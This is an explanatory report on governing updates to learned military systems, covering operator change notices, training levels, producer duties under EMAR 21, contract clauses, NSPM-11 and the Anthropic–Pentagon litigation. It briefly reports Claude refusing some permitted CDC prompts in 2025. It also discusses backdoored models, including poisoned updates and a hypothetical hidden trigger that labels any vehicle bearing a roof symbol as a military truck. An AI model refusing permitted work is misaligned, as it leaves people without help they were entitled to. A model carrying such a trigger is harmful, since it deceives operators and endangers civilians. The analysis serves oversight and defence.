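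Some units will be out of contact when an update is released. They should normally stay on the old version, which is still approved unless an official has withdrawn it. The programme office should keep a list of which version each unit has. If the old version turns out to have a dangerous fault, the office should send the shortest useful instruction by any means available, including voice radio or courier.

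If nobody can reach a unit, the only protection is one built into the system beforehand. For example, after 30 days without contact, the recogniser could stop offering the label "military truck" and mark every object as "vehicle", so that the operator has to identify each one. Switching the whole system off on an expiry date would be much riskier, especially for a ship's defensive gun, because an isolated crew may be under attack.

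### What the existing channels are good for

Armed forces already have channels for announcing changes, though most predate learned models. One is the software version description, the technical record that comes with a release. It lists the files, changes, known faults and installation steps, mainly for engineers and maintainers. The new version's digital fingerprint belongs in this record, but a warning about ambulances placed there would probably never reach the crew.

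Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and to include this record in the software's evidence package. This should help whoever drafts a change notice. But the training Harper describes is for development teams, and the article mentions no duty to brief operators.

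A flight-manual supplement changes the official procedure, so it is the right channel if operators must confirm targets differently from now on, but it usually needs a formal review, which takes time. A safety message is faster and suits a newly discovered danger with a simple interim remedy, such as the regular restarts that the Patriot crews needed. A mandatory technical order requires maintainers to make a change by a deadline, and the most urgent kind can keep equipment out of use until they have done so. Such an order ensures that the drone has the new file, but the operator may still know nothing about the change.

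Aircrews also have a flight crew information file, a collection of notices to read before flying. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-215_ACCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its rules on flight manuals, added guidance on these files. Under another Air Force supplement, units can't use the file to change a flight manual. Under an Air Force Reserve checklist reproduced by SafetyCulture, safety officers in some squadrons make sure that all aircrew acknowledge posted safety information, and can track this by hand or automatically. An update that alters the confirmation procedure therefore needs both the file, to show that aircrew have opened the notice, and a flight manual supplement, which has the authority to change what they do.

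### Choosing the level of training

Civil aviation grades the differences between related aircraft from A to E, and the grade determines how pilots train. Under the current American guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), an FAA board evaluates new or modified aircraft to set the minimum training, checking and recent practice that pilots need. The middle column of this table gives the levels in their long-established form, and the drone examples are invented.

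| Level | How pilots train | A comparable drone update |
|---|---|---|
| A | They read a bulletin or a revised manual page | A menu item with a new name |
| B | They take a lesson with slides, video or a computer | A new map display that shows the same information |
| C | They practise on a device that reproduces the system, then take a check | A recogniser that makes a new kind of error |
| D | They practise manoeuvres on a more capable training device, then take a check | A drone that keeps following a truck after losing its radio link |
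| E | They train and take a check in a full simulator or the aircraft | An attack drone that no longer waits for a human to confirm the target |

The level depends on what the person has to know and do, so a modest engineering change can rank high. For example, an FAA notice reproduced by Justia (2007) reports that evaluators rated the flight deck differences between the Boeing 767-400 and the older 767-200, such as displays and switch positions, at level D.

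A retrained recogniser may look the same as the old version, with the same screen and switches, so someone who compares the two by looking at them would choose level A. The programme office has to choose the level from the test results. Level C is a sensible minimum for any update with a new weakness that operators must catch, because reading about a weakness is different from spotting it in a few seconds on a moving picture.

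The producer shouldn't choose the level, since more training makes its update more expensive. Boeing wanted to spare 737 MAX pilots the simulator, which meant keeping the difference at level B. The board has since changed its methods. According to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, evaluations of new large airliners must now include airline pilots with varying experience, from American and foreign carriers. A test body could likewise try a draft notice on a new operator, a veteran and someone from an allied unit before sending it to everyone. Expert test operators are poor judges of whether a notice is clear, because they already know what it means.

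### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for training and the design of controls, but it doesn't require anyone to tell operators about each update. Under the directive, a weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Showing the version name on the screen would be a natural way to meet the status requirement, though the directive doesn't mention it.

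The division of work between operator and system matters because it can change without visible sign. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still decides whether to engage. If a new setting or procedure moved that decision to the drone, a notice listing only changes to the model would omit the most important change.

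The directive requires the military services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and tactics. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to defeat it. Commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, certification and operator training. This arguably bars a commander from using a system after an update has made the training wrong. But "periodically" could mean once a year, in which case a recogniser updated monthly could change eleven times between reviews.

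An urgent-need waiver removes the senior review but leaves these training duties in place. Congress has also legislated on such waivers, in a provision titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", which AGORA summarises in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Legislators learn from such a notification that officials have skipped a review, but it does not help a crew.

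The White House memorandum of June 2026 has a similar gap, because the information companies must give the government about their changes could reach the programme office and go no further. The memorandum also orders a curriculum on using AI and on its current capabilities and limits. This general knowledge is useful, but it doesn't cover what a particular update changed. One sentence in the overdue revision of the directive could require a change notice for every update that affects an operator's task.

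### A model notice

The retrained recogniser in the worked comparison failed because it misidentified 24 of 200 medical vehicles. Suppose the producer trains another candidate that misidentifies six, the most the limit allows. The old version misidentified four, all as civilian vans, but the new one mistakes five of the six for military trucks. The test body clears it because a human confirms every target, so the clearance depends on operators knowing about this error. The notice could read as follows.

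| Change notice | Recogniser version 7, replacing version 6 |
|---|---|
| Before you fly | Pass the 20-minute practice set. Until then, your drone will start in version 6. |
| What is different | Version 7 finds most striped trucks. In tests it found 270 of 300. Version 6 found 120. |
| Where it is worse | It sometimes calls a striped medical or civilian vehicle a military truck. In tests it did this with 5 of 200 medical vehicles (version 6: none) and 9 of 150 striped civilian vans (version 6: 3). |
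| What you must do | Before you confirm any striped vehicle as a target, look at its roof and at least one side for a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. If you can't see both, don't confirm. A vehicle without an emblem may still be civilian, so carry out all your usual checks. |
| What you can stop doing | You no longer need to search every road by eye for striped trucks. Version 7 still misses about one in ten. |
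| What we don't know | We don't know why version 7 makes these errors. The true rate for medical vehicles could be twice the test rate. We had no pictures of striped vehicles in rain or under netting. |
| How to identify it | The top left corner of the video shows R7. Version 6 shows R6. If you see anything else, don't fly. |
| How to report a surprise | Press MARK and say what you saw. If version 7 calls a medical vehicle a military truck, tell your commander at once. |
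| How to go back | Your commander can order a return to version 6, and must do so after two confirmed errors on medical vehicles. After the return, search for striped trucks by eye again. |

An ordinary release note might say only that version 7 raises accuracy from 94% to 95.5%. That is true, but it leaves out the ambulances and may persuade some operators to check less. The model notice omits overall accuracy because operators can't act on it.

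The row on what operators can stop doing is easy to forget. Operators have limited attention, so each new check has to replace something else. If the drone reports 240 objects an hour and 15 of them are striped vehicles, checking each for 20 seconds takes five minutes. If the enemy paints stripes on most of its vehicles and 150 of the objects are striped, the checks take 50 minutes of every hour, which is more than operators can spare.

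Reports of unexpected behaviour should go to the test body as well as the producer. The draft defence bill that Liang describes would also require weapons to give adequate monitoring data to the people controlling them. Without such data, an operator may notice something odd but be unable to say what the system did.

Model cards could supply much of the change notice's content. These short documents set out a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test strategies to include them. Each card describes a single version for many kinds of reader, so the programme office could draft the notice by comparing the old and new versions' cards, provided it then checks which differences matter to operators.

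### Explaining a change that nobody can explain

The producer may not know why the new version confuses ambulances with trucks, but the notice can still describe when it happens. Testers know that the errors occurred on striped vehicles, but they are only guessing if they say the stripes caused them. If the real cause is a dark line of windows, an operator who thinks it is the stripes will trust the label on an ambulance that has the same windows but no stripes. The notice should therefore leave out causes or clearly mark them as guesses.

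Before-and-after examples help retrain operators. The operator sees a picture with the labels that the old and new versions gave it, and can pick up features that the testers never put into words. Poorly chosen pictures can teach the wrong lesson, though. If all the examples show ambulances from the left, operators may watch only for that view. If every example shows an error, they may start to reject correct labels too.

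Operators learn very little from a practice set with a realistic error rate. At the test rate of 5 in 200, a set of 40 pictures of medical vehicles would contain one error on average. Instructors should therefore include many more errors than operators will meet in the field. They should also tell operators that the rate is inflated, or the operators will think the new version is hopeless. The great advantage of a practice set is immediate feedback, which operators rarely get in combat.

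Pictures are enough to brief operators on a change to a recogniser, but not on a change in how a drone moves or when it hands back control. An operator whose drone now follows trucks after losing its radio link needs to practise this in simulation, including the moment when the link returns and the drone is somewhere unexpected.

### Too many notices and too many versions

An operator who uses five systems with monthly updates would receive 60 notices a year if each update came with one. If most of them describe changes that don't affect the job, the operator will learn to dismiss notices without reading them, including important ones such as the notice about ambulances. The programme office should send operators a notice only when an update changes what they must do, what they can trust or what they will see, and should record all other changes in the version description.

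Bundling updates would also help. Each release takes some of every operator's time and makes some habits obsolete, so it may be better to release four small improvements together. However, a fix for a dangerous fault shouldn't wait for other improvements.

Notices are also written for operators who know the previous version. An operator returning from three months' leave may have last flown version 6 and find version 9 on the drone. Reading the three notices in order could mislead them, because version 8 may have fixed a weakness that version 7 introduced. They need one notice that compares version 9 with version 6. Units should therefore record which version each operator last flew, and the programme office should keep a single page of known weaknesses and replace it with each update.

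Briefing operators is harder when a unit's drones run different versions. Suppose half the drones have version 6, half have version 7, and operators take whichever is ready. They must search by eye for striped trucks with one version and check striped vehicles with the other, and they will sometimes mix these up. It is better to update the whole unit between shifts or assign each operator to one version. If neither is possible, operators can take both precautions on every flight, which is slower but doesn't require them to remember which version they have.

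The drone's operator is not the only person who sees its labels. A planner at headquarters may see "military truck" on a shared map without knowing that the label came from a drone, let alone which software version produced it. The map should show the version with each label, and planners who use the labels to choose targets also need the update notice.

### Secrecy, allies and updates under fire

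A good change notice lists weaknesses that an enemy who captured it could use to fool the recogniser. One way to reduce this risk is to give operators the actions and the conditions that call for them, but keep the test figures in a more closely guarded annex. Secrecy doesn't justify leaving out the actions. An instruction such as "Check the roof and one side of every striped vehicle" does reveal something, but an operator who doesn't know it may confirm an attack on an ambulance.

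Allied users may work under different rules. Britain's standard is human oversight, while NATO's principle, which The Cove quotes, is "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. An instruction to "confirm" a target may therefore mean different steps in different armies. The lending force should list the physical actions required and let the ally fit them into its own procedure. If it can't share even that list, it shouldn't give the ally the new version.

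Operators may not have time for a 20-minute practice set during an attack, so the programme office can prepare a version of the notice that fits in one radio message: "R7 loaded. Finds striped trucks. May call striped ambulances military. Check roof and side before confirming. If you can't see both, don't confirm. R6 still available." Operators can understand this within half a minute, though nobody has checked whether they can apply it.

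The commander can partly make up for that by narrowing the task. Operators who have had only the radio message could use version 7 to find vehicles, while someone who has done the practice confirms the targets. The unit would gain most of the benefit against striped trucks without relying on operators whose understanding is untested for the decision to strike. The shortened briefing should also expire at a set point, such as the next change of shift, or it will become the normal one.

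### Systems that keep learning

If a system changes its own parameters during a flight, no one can issue notices fast enough to keep its crew up to date. The crew of a jammer that learns can still know what it may change, what its fixed limits prevent, and what it does when it reaches them. The briefing then covers a range of behaviour instead of a particular software version. Briefers might tell the crew that the jammer can try new techniques against unfamiliar radars, that it can't transmit on friendly frequencies, and that it will return to its approved settings if it mislabels a known friendly radar.

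Operators also need information from the display, which could mark each label as "approved" or "learned in flight" and show how many signals the system has learned since take-off. An operator could then treat the learned labels as suggestions. If the aircraft returns to its approved parameters after landing, the system will match the next crew's training. If the changes persist, the next crew needs a handover from the last one, supported by the log of what the system learned.

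For some systems, officials may be unable to write any description that helps an operator predict what the system will do. It would then be wrong to rely on that operator to catch the system's errors. The fixed limits would have to be enough by themselves, or the system would have to do a less dangerous job.

### Signs that a briefing worked

A list of acknowledgements shows only that people received the notice. To check whether they understood it, a unit can start by quantifying measures from the Department of Defense's manual, such as whether users can predict the system's actions. Under the manual, testers also evaluate the instructions that users receive.

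Before the first flight, each operator could review 16 pictures of striped vehicles with version 7's labels, half of them wrong. None of the pictures should have appeared in the training. To pass, the operator must reject at least seven of the eight wrong labels and accept at least six of the eight right ones. An operator who guesses at random has a 3.5% chance of meeting the first condition and about a 0.5% chance of meeting both. An operator who rejects every label meets the first condition but fails the second, which matters because such an operator would make the recogniser useless.

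The drone's logs can show whether operators change their behaviour. After a successful briefing, they should zoom in on striped vehicles much more often and spend less time searching roads by eye. If they zoom in more on everything, they have probably lost confidence in the recogniser generally. If they zoom in on striped vehicles for only two seconds each, they may not be properly checking them.

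Other signs depend on later information. Once reviewers establish what a vehicle was, they can count how many of version 7's errors the operators caught. If many operators report being surprised by something that was in the notice, the notice was unclear or people didn't read it. An absence of reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody uses the button. Instructors should repeat the short test after two weeks, since people can pass on the day and then slip back into old habits.

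The programme office can also test the notice before sending it out. It could give one draft to a random half of a group of operators and another draft to the rest, and compare how many wrong labels each half catches. If 40 operators each see eight wrong labels, they make 320 decisions in an evening. If neither draft gets most people past the pass mark, the weakness is probably too hard to spot at the speed of the job. The new version should then stay locked until the producer reduces the error or the commander gives operators more time for each target.

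## What the producer must keep doing after delivery

A change notice to operators can cover only the faults that somebody has found and reported. The producer is often best placed to find them, because it has the training data, the old versions and the engineers who built both. But it has less reason to keep working on a system after the buyer has accepted and paid for it. The buyer therefore needs to know which duties the producer still has and where each one comes from.

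| Duty | Military aircraft, where a state has adopted the European rules | Most other military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance | Regulation, for faults that could affect safe flight | Contract |
| Report defects | Regulation, normally within 72 hours if the defect may be unsafe | Contract |
| Correct defects | Regulation, if the authority requires a correction | Contract, usually a warranty or paid support |
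| Disclose what each update changes | Regulation, for manuals, maintenance instructions and training requirements | Contract |
| Preserve old versions and training records | Regulation for design information and test reports; contract or good practice for training data | Contract or good practice |
| Support independent tests | Regulation during certification, contract afterwards | Contract |
| Give notice before support ends | Contract or good practice | Contract or good practice |

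Ordinary legislation adds few duties to those in this table. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in service, but exempts exclusively military ones. The main American documents, Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101, bind Defense Department officials, so a company has to do what they describe only if its contract requires it.

### The duties that come with an aircraft design

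The most developed military rules cover aircraft. The European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2025) is a shared text that closely follows the EU's civil aviation rules. It takes effect in a country when that country adopts it in its own military regulations. Germany's version is DEMAR 21, and the Bundeswehr's *AMC und GM zur DEMAR 21* gives guidance on it. The duties fall on the holder of the type certificate, a military authority's approval of an aircraft design. The holder is usually the company that designed the aircraft.

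Suppose a drone with learned flight-control software sometimes rolls sharply in gusts. Under EMAR 21, the holder must already have a system for collecting and analysing reports of such faults, and must tell all known operators about that system. If the fault may be unsafe, the holder must report it to the authority within 72 hours of identifying the possible danger, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. If the fault comes from the design, the holder must investigate it and tell the authority what it proposes to do.

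If other drones are likely to have the same fault, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, an order that identifies the danger, the affected aircraft, the required action and the deadline. The holder proposes the correction and, after the authority approves it, sends instructions to all known operators. The holder must also keep the manuals up to date and tell operators about any change to the minimum pilot training.

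These duties continue after any warranty period ends. A type certificate has no expiry date, but it stays valid only while the holder complies with the rules. The holder can transfer it only to an organisation able to take on the same duties, which makes it harder for a company to escape them by selling an old design to a firm with no engineers. But the holder's listed duties don't include giving notice before support ends.

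### How far the aircraft rules reach learned software

Airworthiness means that an aircraft is fit to fly safely. The drone that rolls in gusts clearly falls under the reporting duty, even though its software is a trained model. A drone whose recogniser mistakes ambulances for military trucks may still fly safely, so its producer could discover the error and have no duty under EMAR 21 to report it. The certificate holder is also responsible for integrating weapons and other systems onto the aircraft, but this responsibility most naturally covers whether those systems work safely with the aircraft, not whether a label on the screen is right.

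It is also unclear whether the rules would class a retrained recogniser as a minor or a major change. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability, "operational characteristics" or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major. New flight-control parameters would almost certainly be a major change. For a recogniser, the classification depends on whether "operational characteristics" includes how well the drone finds trucks, which is arguable either way.

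The record-keeping duty covers design information, drawings and test reports. A parameter file should count as design information because it determines what the software does. It is less clear whether training data counts, since the text doesn't mention it. An authority could settle this by listing training data among the records it expects when it first certifies the aircraft.

Drift causes a different problem. Suppose a drone's learned landing software relies on pale runways, and an air force resurfaces its runways in black. The producer would have to report a dangerous landing, because the reporting duty covers any occurrence that may lead to an unsafe condition. But the authority must issue a directive only if the danger comes from a deficiency in the aircraft, and the producer could argue that the drone still matches its approved design.

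The 72-hour limit suits aircraft that change every few months. A unit that retrains its software every night could install three more versions before a report on the first one was due. For such a system, the contract should require a report before the next flight. EMAR 21 applies only to aircraft, so the buyer of a mine-hunting underwater drone has to write all seven duties into the contract.

### What the buyer has to put in the contract

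The Department of Defense tells its test organisations, in Manual 5000.101, to help programme managers write contracts that give testers access to:

- the developer's computing environment and its system for tracking versions
- the training and validation data
- the models, including their architecture and trained parameters
- the training methods, including the settings the developer chose
- the documents on safety, software, hardware and mission performance
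- software emulations of the system, and documents that describe how its parts connect

The programme manager must also obtain the data rights that testers need to evaluate the model. These are permissions to use, copy, alter or share something, and a buyer can have a file without having all of them. The manual's list covers the rights needed for evaluation, so an army that wants to retrain the model itself, or pay another company to do so, should buy those permissions separately.

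Missing rights may cause no trouble until the first serious update.

| What the buyer failed to secure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A copy of every parameter file | The producer deletes the old version and units can't roll back to it |
| Sight of the training data | Testers can't tell whether the model has already seen their test images |
| Permission to retrain with the old data | A unit retrains on striped trucks alone and the model forgets green ones |
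| The training settings | A second company has to guess how the producer built the model |
| Permission to share the model | Only the original producer can make the next version, and it sets the price |
| The interface documents | Testers can't connect the new version to their simulator |

Overlap between the test and training data can inflate a model's score. Suppose 3,000 of the testers' 10,000 images were also in the training set. The model gets all of these right because it has seen them before, and gets 90% of the other 7,000 right. Its score is (3,000 + 6,300) / 10,000, or 93%. If the pass mark is 92%, the model passes, although it would fail on new images. Testers can't check for this overlap without access to the training data.

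Even a buyer with the right permissions can have trouble accessing the data, as the Pentagon's test office did after losing a support contract.

Producers have fair objections to handing everything over. Training data may be a trade secret or belong to another customer, and a company that gives up its exclusive position will charge more. Letting testers examine the data on the producer's computers without taking a copy is often a workable compromise. The producer can also deposit the model and its records with a neutral third party, which releases them if the producer goes bankrupt or stops support. The buyer should negotiate these terms while several companies are still competing for the contract.

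The cost of storage is a poor reason to discard old versions. A recogniser with 100 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 400 megabytes. Saving a new version every night for a year would take 146 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The images take more space, but the producer needs to store each one only once.

The manual excludes generative AI, so its access provisions don't cover large language models. A company that sells one is unlikely to hand over its training data, and few buyers could inspect that much text anyway. Buyers of these models should concentrate on getting a fixed copy of each version, enough time to test it and a promise that the supplier won't change it.

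### The American rule on vendor changes

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, requires all American national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity or adversary is able to materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule also covers the ability to prevent use of the system, disable it or degrade it.

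Because the rule uses the word "capability", a company's promise not to change a fielded model wouldn't be enough if its engineers could still log in and replace the parameter file. The agency has to remove that access, for example by running the model on its own computers and configuring them to reject any file without a government digital signature.

The memorandum defines eleven terms, but not "materially modify". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval". Without the word "materially", the rule would cover even a corrected menu label, and it rules out approval after the change. The memorandum is the binding text, but a cautious contract official might follow the fact sheet. A sensible contract would treat any change that could alter the system's output as material.

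Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have shown a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement extends to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls termination the "backstop" for the rule. It is a clumsy backstop because a single unapproved update is hardly a repeated pattern, and ending the contract may remove the only company that can repair the model.

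### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute about control of updates involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The Pentagon had used versions of Claude built for national security since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused in February 2026. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

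The government's argument changed during the litigation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

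Anthropic said that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government didn't dispute this. A delivered Claude model is frozen, so Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model before it is approved for use.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the law behind the first designation concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not open refusal of a contract term. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had skipped required procedures. She observed that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. The Pentagon did not explain in its record why its own tests would fail to catch drift or hidden biases.

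Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the second designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions,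 but the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and the law doesn't apply to a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The two rulings are compatible because they apply different definitions, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions under the narrower law. As a result, only one of the two designations remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive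 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

This dispute is useful to a buyer because it distinguishes the delivered model from the next one. A buyer that runs a frozen copy on computers the supplier can't reach avoids most of the danger of sudden interference. It can also refuse any particular new version, but refusing all of them would eventually leave it with an outdated model. Once it accepts one, its protection depends on testing, which might miss a planted trigger that appears only in rare inputs. The poisoned version the government fears is therefore technically possible. That risk applies to every supplier, including the one that replaces Anthropic, so a buyer needs the same tests and records whichever company it trusts.

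### Urgent fixes, hosted models and withdrawal

A rule that keeps producers out of fielded systems also prevents them from repairing those systems quickly. Suppose a producer learns on a Friday night that attackers can take over its drones through a flaw in the video-decoding software, and it has a fix by midnight. NSPM-11 forbids the producer from having the ability to install the fix itself, and if it has to wait for an official to return on Monday, the drones will stay vulnerable all weekend.

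The best solution is to have someone on duty who can approve a fix at any hour. The technical check can be short if the fix leaves the parameter file unchanged. At 20 images a second, a computer can run the recogniser on 10,000 stored images in a little over eight minutes and confirm that every output is the same. A fix to the video decoder may fail this check, though, because it could round colours slightly differently and so change the recogniser's input. A few new errors are better than a hijacked drone, so the commander might still accept the fix and narrow the drone's task.

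The government could also approve a class of security fixes in advance and let the producer send them immediately. This arguably satisfies the requirement for knowledge and approval if the producer reports each fix. But the producer could then include other changes in what it labels a security fix. The drone should therefore check the parameter file's fingerprint against the approved one and not start if they differ.

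Hosted models, which users reach over a network, are harder to control because the company running the servers can replace the model without any visible change on the user's screen. Moving the model to an outside cloud takes control away from its maker but may give it to the cloud company, which is also a commercial entity under the memorandum. Unless the government controls the servers or the digital keys, it is relying on the promise of whichever company does.

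A buyer that has to rely on such a promise can at least watch for changes, for example by sending the model the same 200 questions every morning and comparing the answers. If an unannounced replacement would answer 2% of such questions differently, there is a 98% chance that at least one answer changes (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). This works only if the unchanged model reliably gives the same answers. Many hosted language models vary their wording at random, so the buyer would have to use questions with short, definite answers.

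The buyer also has to know which version it has. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial model instead of one tailored to government work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to correct this, and the court saw no sign of malice or negligence.

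A producer that can't see how the armed forces use its system can analyse only the faults they report to it. Anthropic, for example, can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it can't monitor how well its model answers them. The contract must therefore give the buyer a duty too, such as sending a monthly sample of errors with the secret details removed.

The hardest case arises when a producer wants to withdraw a system because it has become unsafe. Suppose the producer finds that someone has planted a trigger in its recogniser, so that it identifies any vehicle with a certain symbol on the roof as a military truck. Its engineers may want to switch the recogniser off everywhere at once. But they don't know which units are in combat, and a crew that suddenly loses its system may die. The armed forces do know, so they should make the decision.

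Officials may respond badly to a producer's warning, because those who have spent years on a programme have reasons to play it down and the civilians at risk have no part in the decision. A contract can reduce this danger by requiring the producer to send its warning to the independent test body as well as the programme office, and by requiring a written answer within hours. The producer should also remain free to stop making new versions of a system that it considers unsafe. Even with these measures, a government could still use a version against the producer's advice.

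A producer may also want to withdraw because it objects to how the customer uses a system that works as intended. Such an objection doesn't require an immediate stop, so the contract can state the permitted uses at the start and set a notice period for withdrawal. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Pentagon's order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days. A weapon component that needs new tests and a new legal review could easily take longer to replace.

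### A specimen clause on updates

This clause is illustrative. The time limits are invented, and lawyers would have to fit the wording to the law that governs the contract.

1. Only the Buyer may install an update on a fielded system, and only after approving it. The Supplier must not keep any means of changing or disabling a fielded system.
2. With each update, the Supplier must deliver the complete file, its digital fingerprint, a list of the changes and the reasons for them, and a description of any new training data. It must also deliver old and new test results for each critical group and identify every group in which performance fell.
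3. The Buyer must decide on an urgent security fix within four hours, at any time of day. The Supplier must state whether the fix could alter the system's outputs.
4. The Supplier must report any fault that could endanger people within 24 hours of first suspecting it, even if it does not yet know the cause.
5. The Supplier must keep every delivered version, with its training data and settings, for ten years after the Buyer last uses it. The Buyer's testers may examine these records on request.
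6. If the Supplier considers a version unsafe, it must immediately tell the Buyer and the test body, which must reply in writing within 12 hours. The Supplier may stop making new versions.
7. The Supplier must give 18 months' notice before it ends support, and must then deliver everything the Buyer needs to maintain the last version.

Suppliers would probably resist the second item most, because it makes them document their own failures. The buyer could hold back a tenth of the price of each update until the test body has compared the supplier's figures with its own. The third item binds the buyer. A buyer that can't staff a duty desk at night shouldn't agree to it, because a fix that arrived overnight would put the buyer in breach of contract.

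### Who counts as the producer

In practice, several parties may build the system, rather than the single company assumed so far. One company may train the recogniser on images from the army, and a second may fit it to the drone. If the drone then mislabels an ambulance, the first company can blame the images, the second can blame the model, and the army can blame the way the second company compressed the model, perhaps each with some justification.

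Under EMAR 21, every certificate has a holder, and whoever obtained approval for a change remains responsible for it. The aircraft's certificate holder is responsible for the integration of the systems on board. It may delegate its duties to other organisations, but it must show that its agreements with them ensure the work gets done. An outside company that makes a major change needs a supplemental type certificate, and must then collect, report and investigate faults in the part it changed.

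A contract can do much the same for systems that aren't aircraft. The buyer names one lead company, usually the integrator that fits the parts together, and that company answers for every update. It must then get matching promises from its suppliers. This fails if a small integrator depends on a large company for its model and that company won't accept the terms. An integrator can't keep a promise to report faults within 24 hours if its supplier only reports them once a month. The buyer should therefore read the agreements between the companies as well as its own.

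Whoever supplies the field data should have duties too. If an army finds that one unit labelled 400 farm trailers as rocket launchers, it must be able to tell every company that trained on those images. That requires a record of which software versions were trained on which batch of data. Where many companies can draw on one pool of data, as in Ukraine, a single bad batch could affect many types of drone.

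When the armed forces retrain a model themselves, they become the producer of the new version and take on the producer's duties. The European Defence Agency includes defence ministries among the organisations that may need a certificate. A government body can hold a type certificate if it has an agreement with a design organisation that has access to the design data. The same principle would suit a unit that retrains its recogniser overnight. Someone has to keep the records, test the result, warn operators and report faults, and a few technicians can't do all of this in one night. A central team could keep the records and receive the reports, while the unit does the labelling and training.

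The original company should remain responsible for the version it delivered and for any training tools it supplied. If the contract lets it end support as soon as a unit retrains the model, the unit has to choose between keeping an outdated recogniser and losing support. But it would be unfair to hold the company responsible for images it never saw. Running each failure through both versions is a reasonable first way to divide responsibility. In the earlier comparison, the retrained recogniser got 24 medical vehicles wrong, including two that the old version had also got wrong. If a unit had done that retraining, the company would have to deal with those two errors and the unit would investigate the other 22.

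That division can change after investigation. If the company's training tool discards old images by default and its instructions don't mention this, much of the blame for the 22 errors belongs with the company. The comparison is possible only if someone has kept the old version exactly as the unit received it.

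## Who answers when an updated system causes harm

Comparing the old and new versions of a system can show which update introduced an error, but not who is responsible for the deaths the error caused. A state may owe reparation under international law, a soldier may have committed a crime, and a producer may owe damages. Someone may also be morally to blame, whatever the courts decide. An update affects each of these kinds of responsibility differently.

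| Question | What has to be true | What an update can change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the state responsible? | The act belongs to the state and breaches one of its international obligations | What the state could feasibly have checked before the attack |
| Is a commander or operator guilty of a crime? | That person committed a defined crime with the required state of mind, or failed in a duty to prevent or punish one | What that person knew about the new version |
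| Does the producer owe damages? | A defect or the producer's carelessness caused the harm | Who made or controlled the faulty version |
| Is anyone morally to blame? | That person acted badly and had a fair chance to act better | Whether they could have learned of the new weakness |

In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command blamed human error and equipment failures in its investigation, released in April 2016. The military disciplined 16 people and offered payments to victims' families, but it brought no criminal charges because the crew had not meant to hit a hospital.

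### States, commanders and operators

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if a soldier disobeyed orders or the state didn't intend the harm. But a civilian's death doesn't by itself prove a breach of the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake after such checks can still be a breach.

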